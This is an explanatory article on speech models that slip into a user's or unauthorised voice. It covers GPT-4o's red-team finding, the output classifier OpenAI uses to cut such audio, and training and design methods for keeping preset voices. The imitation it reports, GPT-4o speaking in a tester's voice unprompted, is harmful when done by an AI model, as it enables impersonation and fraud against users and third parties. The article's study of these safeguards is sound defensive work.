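# Output classifiers that stop speech models from imitating users' or unauthorized voices

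## What testers found in GPT-4o, and the terms needed to follow it

A voice classifier is a program that checks whether a speech model's audio is in the voice its developer assigned, and cuts the audio off if it is not. This is useful because a model that generates sound directly can speak in many voices, including the user's. The best-known case is GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI released a short recording of the fault with its *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published on 8 August 2024. In the recording, GPT-4o shouts "No!" partway through an answer, then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. Until then the assistant has a male voice, according to Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature, now I'm terrified*. The tester speaks at the start of the clip, so listeners can compare the two voices.

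During testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported "rare instances" of unintended imitation, in which a model speaks in the user's voice or another voice from its input without being asked to. The company did not publish a rate, or the counts of imitations and conversations needed to calculate one, so "rare" could mean one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. Even a rate from these tests would be hard to apply to ordinary use, because the testers were trying to make the model misbehave and worked with several unfinished versions of it.

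### How the testing worked

The testers were red teamers, people a developer asks to probe a system for faults and dangers, usually before release. OpenAI brought in more than 100 from outside the company, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first three they used an internal tool, and in the last they used ChatGPT's iOS app, as a customer would.

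| Phase | Testers | Versions of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints (snapshots from partway through development) | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates, with improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges |
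| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time |

The testers had broad instructions to explore what the model could do, look for new risks, and try to defeat the safety measures as OpenAI added them. The list of topics included impersonation and identifying people.

OpenAI does not say in which phase or phases the imitation appeared, which makes the finding harder to interpret. If it appeared only in phase 1, in single exchanges with early checkpoints, it might have vanished by launch, whereas the model tested in phase 4 was very close to the product. OpenAI does concede that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", so training had not removed it by August.

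*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) cites the imitation as an example of red teamers discovering a new kind of risk. Human listeners were well placed to catch it because they heard the audio. In most of its automated tests, OpenAI scored only the text of the model's reply, which is the same whatever voice the model uses. OpenAI later reused some of the testers' data to test its safeguards on a wider range of voices, and found that its voice classifier performed unevenly across languages.

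### One model in place of three

GPT-4o could unintentionally imitate a user's voice because of how it handles sound. ChatGPT's earlier Voice Mode was a cascaded system, a voice assistant built as a chain of separate programs. A speech recognition program transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech program read it aloud. OpenAI's launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (13 May 2024), put the average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The text model also received no tone of voice or background noise, because a transcript leaves these out. But passing on only text had a protective side effect, because the text-to-speech program had no recording of the user to copy.

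GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio with no separate text-to-speech step. It answers in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people answer each other, and it can pick up a speaker's tone or reply with a laugh. But it also predicts each next sound from input that includes the user's voice, so it could imitate that voice.

Both designs remain in use. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* still includes the cascaded design, which it calls "chained", for software developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. The guide also covers full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time.

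### Voices as numbers

Speech-to-speech models usually represent sound as audio tokens, which are discrete codes that each stand for a short slice of compressed sound. The model reads and predicts these tokens much as a text model reads and predicts pieces of words.

A preset voice is one the developer has approved and built into the product. ChatGPT had four at the time, according to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, and OpenAI had made them with voice actors. The chosen voice is the voice the model is supposed to use in a given conversation.

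Engineers commonly compare two voices by converting each clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same speaker. The similarity score of two clips is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The score rises towards 1 as the voices become more alike.

A classifier that works from such scores needs a cut-off, and it blocks audio that scores below it. Its errors are either false alarms, where it blocks audio even though the model was using the chosen voice, or misses, where it lets through audio in the wrong voice. Raising the cut-off reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

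### Fraud and accident

OpenAI separates two risks in the system card, one of which is deliberate impersonation. If the product allowed it, somebody could upload a recording of a person and ask GPT-4o to deliver a speech in that person's voice. This could harm the person whose voice is copied and anyone who believes the fake, such as a relative who sends money or a voter who hears a statement the candidate never made. OpenAI had already faced this problem with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model, which can copy a voice from a 15-second clip. In the system card, OpenAI only likens GPT-4o's risks to Voice Engine's and mentions using Voice Engine to turn written test questions into speech. This does not support Laptop Mag's claim that GPT-4o's mimicry came from Voice Engine.

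The other risk is the accident in the clip, where the user hears the model speak in the user's own voice. heise online called this uncanny, which fairly describes the harm in most cases. No one loses money, and in a private chat the only listener is the user, who knows the voice is a copy. Ahmad and colleagues accordingly treat the accident as related to fraud and impersonation but discuss it mainly as a matter of user experience, arguing that the assistant should keep to its preset voice. That seems right for a private chat but less so where other people can hear. On a shared call, they would hear the user's voice saying words the user never said.

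The accident is also relevant to deliberate impersonation, because a model that starts speaking in a stranger's voice unprompted has at least some of the ability an impersonator would want. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote on the day the card came out that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice imaginable and that OpenAI had locked this down. One clip and a phrase about rare instances are weak evidence for "almost any" voice, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have restricted the voices so tightly if the model could produce only a handful.

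### What OpenAI did about it

In response, OpenAI trained the model to keep to preset voices, using replies in those voices as examples of ideal output. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the speaker does not match the chosen voice, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. The same check applies whether a fraudster requested the wrong voice or the model produced it by accident. Based on internal tests, OpenAI called the remaining risk "minimal".

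OpenAI describes the classifier's job in two slightly different ways. It first says the classifier detects a voice that is not on the approved list, then says it blocks a speaker who does not match the chosen preset voice. If the assistant switched from one preset voice to another halfway through a conversation, it would pass the first test but fail the second. The second, stricter description is probably right, since OpenAI counted samples of its other preset voices among the deviations the classifier had to catch.

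It is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI restricted the voices after testers found the imitation. OpenAI had already promised in its launch post of 13 May to limit audio output to preset voices at launch. More than 70 outside experts had taken part in the testing by then, and they may or may not have found the imitation. Preventing deliberate cloning was also a good reason for the rule in any case. There is firmer evidence that the testing influenced the checks on the model's output, since Ahmad and colleagues write that data from the red teaming informed both the safeguards and the tests for departures from the preset voice.

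OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o was a "system-level mitigation", which is a repair to what surrounds the model. GPT-4o could still produce the wrong voice, and the classifier was there to stop the user from hearing much of it. Some early coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had repaired the model itself. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user's voice in a noisy background* reported that the issue no longer affected the model, citing an OpenAI spokesman who had described the system-level mitigation to TechCrunch. Willison also described the bug as fixed. The classifier has a drawback for users that a repair to the model would not have, because every false alarm ends a conversation in which nothing was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English.

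### Refusing to name a speaker

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user plays it a voice and asks whose it is. This protects privacy, because anyone with a recording of a stranger could otherwise try to use the model to find out who was talking. The model should still name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the line if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", and OpenAI also lets it identify a speaker when the words in the recording explicitly do so. It should refuse to identify a celebrity reading out a random sentence. The share of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version of the model to 0.98 in the one OpenAI released.

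That safeguard limits what the model tells a user about a voice in its input, while the voice classifier checks how the output sounds. Neither can replace the other; for example, a model could refuse every request to name a speaker and still reply in that speaker's voice.

### Since GPT-4o

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with two full-duplex models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Red teamers tested these models too, with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and impersonation was again among their topics. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists voice cloning among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default", which probably means the models refused requests to copy a voice. The card does not mention accidental imitation. OpenAI checks the new models' output during the conversation,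 but it gives no figures for how well any part of that check recognises a wrong voice.

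## Why a speech model can slip into another voice

OpenAI has not said what caused the imitation. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o sometimes continued the user's speech instead of answering it. This is an inference from how speech models generally work, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's design and weights private. The best-documented comparison is Moshi, a full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released openly in 2024.

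### Predicting the next slice of sound

The speech model Moshi gets its audio tokens from a codec, a program that turns sound into tokens and back (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). The codec cuts speech into 80-millisecond slices and turns each slice into eight tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possible codes. A second of speech therefore takes 100 tokens, while the same second written as English text takes three or four.

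The first of the eight tokens mostly encodes the words, and the other seven encode the fine detail of the sound. That detail includes timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. The codec needs timbre to rebuild speech that sounds like the original speaker. So a model that reads these tokens receives the voice along with the words, even when it doesn't need the voice to answer.

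Moshi predicts speech one slice at a time. If Vₛ stands for all the tokens at step s, the model estimates P(Vₛ | V₀, …, Vₛ₋₁), the probability of each possible next slice given every slice before it. A smaller network then generates the tokens within the slice one by one, each based on the ones before it. Moshi's context covers the last 3,000 slices, or four minutes of conversation.

That formula doesn't mark any one voice as the right one. The model learns to keep a voice steady because, in its training recordings, a person who is speaking will almost certainly sound the same 80 milliseconds later. This makes the model's speech sound like one person throughout, but the model can continue any voice in the context in the same way.

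### Two voices in one context

A conversation with a voice assistant puts at least two voices in the model's context, the user's and the one chosen for the assistant. The chosen voice appears in the assistant's earlier replies and, for GPT-4o, in a voice sample in the system message, the instructions that the developer places at the start of a conversation.

The user's voice can still be recognized from activity deep inside such a model. Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, trained a separate program to decide, from Moshi's internal activity alone, whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Its equal error rate was 6.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the program wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same one. The rate stayed between 5.6%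 and 7.3% across the early, middle and late layers of the network.

The design of the input stage matters a good deal. Kuzmin and colleagues ran the same test on SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model, whose usual input stage was developed from a speech recogniser. The equal error rate was 28.5%, and it fell to 11.2% when they substituted an input stage designed to preserve the sound faithfully. Speech recognition needs little information about timbre, and a recogniser discards much of it, so a model with a recogniser-based input stage probably has less of the user's voice to imitate.

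The experiment used recordings of people reading aloud, and ordinary conversation could give different figures. The result also shows only that the user's voice is available to the model. The explanation depends on this, but much more is needed for the model to speak in that voice.

### Continuing the user's turn

When the user finishes a question, the next voice should be the assistant's. The model has to learn this change of speaker in training, because it otherwise tends to continue in the same voice. If it treats the user's turn as unfinished, the most probable next sound is more of the user's speech, in the user's timbre. The model would then imitate the user through ordinary prediction, without a separate copying step.

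How easily a speech model slips into another voice probably depends on how it stores the two speakers. Several earlier models put both speakers' tokens into a single sequence. Défossez and colleagues point out that this requires properly separated turns, so one missed boundary could be enough to cause a slip. Moshi has two parallel streams, one for its own speech and one for the user's. During a conversation, the user's stream comes from the microphone, and only the tokens in Moshi's own stream are turned into sound.

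Separate streams should make it harder for the model to continue in the user's voice, but they don't remove its ability to do so. Kyutai trained Moshi to predict both streams, so it could generate both sides of a dialogue with no user present. OpenAI has not said how GPT-4o arranges the two speakers' audio.

In another version of this explanation, the model starts its own answer but takes the timbre from the wrong part of the context. The words it speaks could distinguish the two versions, because a model that continues the user's turn should say something the user might have said next, whereas a model that only picks up the wrong timbre should carry on with its own answer. OpenAI could check this against its recorded cases, but the single public clip is not enough to settle the question.

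An experiment by Kuzmin and colleagues could be extended into a more direct test. To protect privacy, they disguised the user's voice before it reached Moshi, which raised the equal error rate from 6.4% to 36.9% but also made Moshi's answers worse. If imitation comes from the voice in the context, a model that receives a disguised voice should imitate that voice and not the user's real one. The team did not check whether Moshi did this.

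### Background noise as a suspected trigger

The system card's passage on unauthorised voices does not mention noise, though some press coverage gave noise as the cause of the imitation. Ars Technica's article, which Readwise reproduces, attributes to the card an episode in which a "noisy input somehow prompted" the imitation. heise online reported only that Ars Technica suspected noise.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor-quality input and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. It does not connect any of these with imitation.

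The noise theory is still plausible, and it fits the continuation account: noise could hide the end of the user's turn, and an interruption could make it unclear who is speaking. But this doesn't show that noise caused GPT-4o's imitations. Testing that would mean playing the model the same conversations with and without noise and counting the imitations, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

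### Copying a voice from a prompt

Copying a voice from context is an ordinary ability of models that predict audio tokens, and researchers were building it on purpose before GPT-4o existed. Google's AudioLM (2022), an early example, could continue the opening of a speech recording for dozens of seconds in the same voice. Microsoft's VALL-E (2023) applied the idea to text-to-speech. It takes text and a short voice sample, then reads the text in that voice, even if the speaker was not in its training data.

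*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model from the French company Mistral that copies a voice from as little as three seconds of speech. Its input is the tokens of the voice sample followed by the tokens of the text, and the model predicts the audio that comes next.

Mistral's model copies voices because of how it is trained. Each training example has a voice sample, a transcript of something else the same speaker said, and the recording of that second passage. Mistral scores the model only on how well it predicts the second recording. The transcript supplies the words, so the model has to get the timbre from the sample. In tests, the model's speech scored higher for similarity to the original speaker than speech from ElevenLabs v3, a commercial rival. Most users of a voice assistant give it a three-second sample of their voice in their first question.

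The model also needs no special component for recognising speakers. Some earlier voice-conversion systems had components that separated the voice from the words. In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) left these out and trained a standard next-token model on about 8.5 million English examples. In each example, the voice sample and the correct output came from the same person. The model learned to repeat the words in a recording of one speaker using another speaker's voice and style.

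Mistral and the MimicLM team both trained their models to copy voices, so their results show that such models can do this but don't measure how often they do it by accident. GPT-4o is somewhat similar to these systems, though. OpenAI writes that it used the ability to generate voices to make the voices for Advanced Voice Mode, and the sample in the system message gives the model a voice to follow. Removing the ability would probably have broken the product.

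*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex NVIDIA model, built on Moshi, that takes its voice from a short sample. The sample goes in the stream that normally carries the model's own speech, while a steady tone fills the user's stream. The model then continues in the sample's voice, as if it had been speaking that way all along.

The average similarity score between sample and output was 0.57, and NVIDIA's released version reached 0.65. Moshi, which has a fixed voice and ignores the sample, scored 0.10, roughly what unrelated voices score. Training Moshi to copy voices took six hours on eight processors and about 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue. With a quarter of that dialogue, the score was still 0.54. Such a small amount of training suggests that Moshi already had most of the ability and had learned to default to one voice.

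A speech model can also reproduce a voice from its training data that never appears in the conversation. Défossez and colleagues tested whether Moshi reproduced the most frequent audio segment in its training set, a 16-second clip. Without a prompt, an early version trained on the raw data did so in 0.13% to 0.19% of 100,000 attempts at the usual settings. After Kyutai removed frequently repeated segments from the data, Moshi never reproduced the clip in the test. The experiment covered only one heavily repeated recording, so it doesn't show how often models reproduce training voices in general. A check that compared the output only with the user's voice would miss such cases.

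### Kyutai's test of Moshi

Kyutai also measured how often Moshi's voice moved towards the other speaker's and published the counts, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4o. Kyutai generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. It then compared the speaker embedding of each segment of Moshi's speech with the embeddings of Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment. It excluded segments that began in the first 15 seconds so that the reference segment would not be matched with itself.

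Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in the remaining 133 (1.3%). Those 133 segments amount to a little more than one per hour of conversation.

Some of these 133 segments may not be imitations. The test only measures which of two references a segment is closer to. If the two speakers sounded alike, or a segment was too short for a reliable embedding, the test could match Moshi's own voice to the other speaker. It could also miss a segment in a third voice if that voice was slightly closer to Moshi's reference. The paper does not report that anyone listened to the 133 segments.

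To look for voice drift, the team sorted segments by when they began.

| Start of segment | Segments | Closer to Moshi's own reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25–30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% |
| 30–35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35–40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% |
| 40–45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% |

Défossez and colleagues conclude that Moshi's voice does not drift, and that training it to answer in one consistent voice was enough to make it robust. The first conclusion holds for the period in the table, which ends at 45 seconds. However, if the table's five groups come from the same 10,382 segments as the main result, they account for only about 97 of the 133 mismatches. The other 36 or so would fall among 331 segments, a rate of about 11%. Those segments began either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds, and the paper does not report which. A cluster near the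 start might only reflect poor reference segments, but a cluster after 45 seconds would be an early sign of drift.

The conversations were also easier than many real ones. The other speaker was synthetic, and the team did not report adding background noise or having anyone try to provoke a change of voice.

### Voices over ten minutes

Results from much longer conversations are less reassuring. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (October 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the full-duplex models Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. Each model held 90 simulated conversations of up to ten minutes. A language model wrote the user's lines in response to the speech model's, and a text-to-speech program spoke them, always in the same voice. A conversation ended early if the speech model failed three times in a row to start a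 reply within three seconds.

The team used each model's first minute of speech as its reference. They cut the later speech into chunks of two to three seconds and scored each chunk for similarity to that reference, so the scores start at the second minute. The numbers in brackets below show how many conversations each average covers. They shrink as conversations end early or contain too little speech to score.

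| Model | 1–2 min | 5–6 min | 8–9 min | 9–10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 (84) | 0.556 (82) | 0.370 (67) | 0.284 (49) |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 (89) | 0.794 (81) | 0.569 (43) | 0.234 (12) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 (87) | 0.762 (78) | 0.757 (48) | 0.734 (27) |
| Moshi | 0.682 (67) | 0.630 (48) | 0.560 (11) | none (0) |

PersonaPlex moved away from its opening voice for most of the conversation, while Raon-SpeechChat held steady for about six minutes and then changed quickly. MiniCPM-o 4.5's voice barely changed, but the model increasingly failed to reply, and two-thirds of its conversations ended early. Moshi has no final score because 87 of its 90 conversations had ended by then and none of the other three had enough speech to score.

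This is evidence of voice drift but not proof of imitation, because Kim and colleagues compared each model's voice only with its own first minute and never with the user's voice. A falling score means the voice has moved away from where it began, but it could have moved towards the user's voice, a third voice, or no recognisable voice at all. Kyutai's test also compared the model's voice with the other speaker's, and that comparison would be easy to add here because the simulated user always had the same voice.

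The speech was also breaking down. The team compared the text that each model produced alongside its speech with a transcript of the audio. In the last minute, the word error rate was 97.9% for PersonaPlex and 98.7% for Raon-SpeechChat, so almost nothing intelligible was left. In one example, Raon-SpeechChat's text was "Let me know when Alright", but the speech recogniser transcribed the audio as "Shyash sh". A speaker embedding of such noises is weak evidence of whose voice it is, so the lowest scores in the table may reflect garbled sound as much as a changed voice.

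The middle of the conversations is better evidence that voices drift. Between the second and fifth minutes, PersonaPlex's score fell from 0.733 to 0.636, while the number of conversations stayed at 84 and its word error rate was still below 10%. Moshi's score fell from 0.682 in the second minute to 0.590 in the eighth, and its word error rate never rose above 2.3%. But its sample shrank from 67 conversations to 43, so part of that fall could come from which conversations remained. Neither result contradicts Kyutai's table, which covers less than the first minute.

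A model may drift because it loses the voice it was following. PersonaPlex takes its voice from a sample at the start of the context, but it keeps only the latest four minutes. If the sample drops out, the model has only its own recent speech to follow, and each small error carries over into what it says next. The timing is consistent with this, since PersonaPlex's score fell slowly until the fourth minute and much faster afterwards. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also starts from a voice sample, but it keeps the whole conversation, and its voice stayed stable. Raon-SpeechChat is harder to fit to this explanation because it also keeps the whole conversation but had no voice sample in these tests. Kim and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish it.

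Their remedy gives it some support. They retrained three of the models to behave late in a conversation as they do in a short, fresh one. They also changed the context to always keep the opening prompt and roughly the last ten seconds in full, and compressed each earlier second into a single token. Over minutes eight to ten, PersonaPlex's similarity score rose from 0.337 to 0.617, and Raon-SpeechChat's from 0.520 to 0.802.

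Retraining alone achieved part of this, with scores of 0.531 and 0.768, but by minutes 18 to 20 those scores had fallen to 0.158 and 0.148. The models that also had the new context still scored 0.579 and 0.767. Keeping the opening prompt may have stopped the voice from drifting, although compressing the older conversation could have had the same effect.

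## How a model is trained to keep to preset voices

OpenAI puts a sample of the chosen voice in GPT-4o's system message and trains the model on ideal answers spoken in that voice. It used this method for all the audio data in post-training, the stage after general training in which a developer uses examples to shape how a model behaves in the product.

### What the examples teach

Each training example contains the voice sample, some speech from a user and the ideal answer. The model predicts the answer piece by piece, and training adjusts it to make the correct pieces more probable. The users' voices varied because OpenAI wanted the model to work equally well for people with different accents. To predict the answers well, the model has to take its timbre from the sample rather than from the user. The examples also teach the model to change voice when the user's turn ends, which is probably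 the step that fails in unintended imitation.

OpenAI has not said how many voices it used, and the number affects what the model learns. If there were only a few, the sample could work as a label for one of the voices used in training, but with thousands, the model has to learn to copy whatever sample it receives. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex is a public example of the larger approach, for which Roy and colleagues drew on 26,296 voice samples, reserving 2,630 for testing. If GPT-4o also learned to copy any sample, anyone able to replace the one in its system message could change its voice, so OpenAI's control of that message is part of the safeguard.

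Post-training of this kind makes imitation less likely, but the model can still do it. The examples change which voice is most probable in situations like those in the training data, without removing what the model learned earlier about producing other voices. Défossez and colleagues on Kyutai's Moshi team give a similar warning about a related fault, the reproduction of training recordings. They note that later training could override fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

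Small risks also add up, because a speech model usually picks each slice of sound at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Moshi's slices last 80 milliseconds, so ten minutes of its speech contain 7,500 of them. If each slice had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a wrong voice, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one slip would be about 0.75%. After a slip, the wrong voice is part of the context, which makes the model likely to continue in it. That fits OpenAI's recording, in which GPT-4o carried on in the wrong voice after shouting "No!".

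Training examples also cover only some situations. PersonaPlex was trained on examples of at most 164 seconds, and in ten-minute tests by Kim and colleagues its voice moved further and further from how it sounded at the start. OpenAI has not said how long GPT-4o's examples were or whether they included noise and interruptions.

The voices in the training examples also need to be consistent. *CharDuplex* (2026), which describes a full-duplex model that plays characters, used one reference recording per speaker to generate training dialogues, then used a separate program to measure how closely the generated voices matched the recordings. Roy and colleagues attribute the higher similarity score of PersonaPlex's released version to a more consistent speech generator, but they changed other training data at the same time, so the generator may not explain all of the improvement.

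### Training on a single voice

Kyutai gave Moshi only one voice, which avoided the problem of choosing between voices. An actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, and Kyutai used the recordings to generate over 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. Moshi's side was always in the actor's voice, while the user's voice changed at random between examples. In some examples, Kyutai added background noise to the user's audio, or a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's speech, like the echo a microphone picks up from a loudspeaker. Because Moshi needs no voice sample during a conversation, an attacker has none to replace.

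Défossez and colleagues write that a consistent voice at this stage of training is enough to guarantee "almost surely" that Moshi uses no other. That claim is too strong, because their own test found mismatches. Moshi had earlier trained on 7 million hours of audio with all the speakers in a single stream, and it easily regained the ability to produce other voices when NVIDIA retrained it.

The main drawback of training a model to speak in only one voice is the lack of choice. A product with nine voices would need nine such models, or a way to switch voices within one model, which would again require a voice sample or something like it. Expressiveness suffers less. Kyutai's training conversations included requests to speak angrily or like a pirate, so Moshi could learn to vary its style while remaining the same speaker.

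### A separate decoder for the voice

Another approach is to split speech generation into two stages. In the text-to-speech system *CosyVoice 2* (2024), a language model converts text into tokens that mainly encode what is said. A separate decoder turns these into sound and adds the timbre, which it takes from a speaker embedding and a reference recording. If the developer fixes the embedding and the recording, the language model has little influence on the voice. *Unispeaker* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments on the previous version of CosyVoice, giving the language model a speaker embedding had minimal effect on the voice, while the decoder's effect was decisive.

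A fixed embedding can keep a voice very steady. *CapTalk* (2026) describes a system that designs voices from written descriptions. With one embedding held fixed and the text varied, the system's utterances had an average similarity score of 0.92 with each other. PersonaPlex's 0.57 isn't directly comparable, because it measures how well the model's output matches an outside recording, not how well its outputs match each other. An average of 0.92 could hide an occasional utterance in the wrong voice.

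The tokens that encode the words also carry a little information about the speaker, and *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) warns that these traces can leak into generated speech. A text-to-speech system starts from text, so there is no user's voice to leak. But in a voice assistant that takes in audio directly, a trace of the user's voice could pass through the language model to the decoder. This would probably alter the chosen voice only slightly, because the decoder still follows the fixed embedding.

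An isolated decoder also cannot respond to the user's tone unless the tokens convey it. Alibaba's Qwen speech models address this by giving the speech stage more context. In these models, a Thinker writes the reply and a Talker speaks it. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Talker that receives the Thinker's internal representations and shares the Thinker's record of the conversation. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one that works from audio and visual features. This context helps the Talker fit its loudness, rhythm and emotion to the conversation, but it could also carry the user's timbre.

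The Qwen team has since dropped the fixed embedding as well. According to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Talker now has its own system prompt, which can describe a voice in words or contain audio tokens from a sample. The team says this gives much finer control than an embedding. It also lets the Talker clone a voice from a user's recording. The design is now close to GPT-4o's, with a voice sample in the prompt and further training on the target speakers. The model's input stage may offer some protection, since the team trained it on pairs of audio and transcripts, and models trained for speech recognition tend to discard timbre.

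*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model that still uses an embedding, a list of 192 numbers. But the embedding takes up a single position ahead of the audio tokens, so it might lose influence in a long conversation, as a voice sample can.

Splitting the model doesn't have to make it slow. The Qwen team gives a theoretical delay before the first sound of 435 milliseconds for the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni and 235 for the smaller, when each handles one conversation at a time. GPT-4o's average is 320 milliseconds. With eight conversations at once, the Qwen delays rise to 955 and 352 milliseconds.

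### Keeping the user's audio out

A cascaded system gives the best protection against imitation of the user, because its text-to-speech stage never receives the user's audio. In ChatGPT's original Voice Mode, that stage was Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result matches how the speaker in a 15-second sample would say the text. OpenAI does not train Voice Engine for any particular speaker, so the sample alone determines the voice. A software error or a break-in that substituted another recording would change the voice.

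Text-to-speech models can also depart from a preset voice without any such interference. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) notes that even recent speech generators confuse speakers and drift in timbre, which matters most when one model voices several characters. In a cascaded assistant, such an error could produce a stranger's voice, but that voice could resemble the user's only by chance.

This protection makes responses slower and less expressive, as it did in ChatGPT's original Voice Mode. Cascaded systems are also designed for people who speak one at a time, but Défossez and colleagues point out that speakers overlap for 10% to 20% of speaking time.

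OpenAI will remove Advanced Voice and Standard Voice, ChatGPT's cascaded option, from the settings on 11 December 2026 and move their users to GPT-Live, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced Voice for now. GPT-Live and Advanced Voice both generate speech from the user's audio, so they depend on training and live checks to keep to the right voice.

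### What red teamers found in GPT-Live

OpenAI briefly reports a better result for GPT-Live than for GPT-4o. Red teamers tested GPT-Live without a classifier that could hide the model's behavior. They held the first round before any safety training and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The GPT-Live system card describes the model as "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, based on the early findings.

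If so, GPT-Live followed the rules on voices before OpenAI trained it for safety. Ordinary training on preset voices could explain this, since OpenAI may not count that as safety training. The full-duplex design may also have helped if, like Moshi's, it keeps the two speakers' audio in separate streams. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

The card doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. This omission matters most for accidental imitation, because red teamers can ask for a cloned voice as often as they like but have to wait for an accident. If they had held 300 conversations without hearing one, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even much lower rates would matter with as many users as ChatGPT has. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features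 such as Voice and Dictation. If each had one voice conversation a week, a fault in one conversation per million would occur about 150 times a week.

In that launch post, OpenAI separately promises that GPT-Live uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards to stop it from imitating a real person. The post does not describe the safeguards, but their inclusion suggests that OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. The promise covers only ChatGPT. Since September, developers who build on GPT-Live-1 have also been able to use custom voices.

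### Casting the preset voices

All these methods assume that the developer has chosen suitable voices. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes in detail how the company selected its first five, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. Its casting agency issued a call on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The actors recorded themselves reading ChatGPT responses, and the casting team drew up an initial list of 14. OpenAI chose the final five, recorded them in San Francisco in June and July, and launched the voices on 25 September. The actors later did more work for GPT-4o's voice features.

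On 11 September, two weeks before that launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson, the actress who had played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*, to become a sixth voice. Johansson declined, and Altman approached her team again on 10 May 2024. Three days later, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with the Sky voice, and Altman posted the single word "her". Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Johansson.

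### The dispute over Sky

Johansson said she was shocked by how "eerily similar" Sky's voice was to her own. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, leaving the four voices ChatGPT had when the system card came out. Johansson said the company had agreed "reluctantly" to the pause (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI maintained that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. It refused to name the actress, citing her privacy.

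The Washington Post found that documents, recordings and interviews supported OpenAI's account. Its article, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, reported that the casting flier did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first approached Johansson, and the actress's agent said the company never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The reporters also listened to short recordings of her first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. This is better evidence of where the voice came from than any comparison with Johansson.

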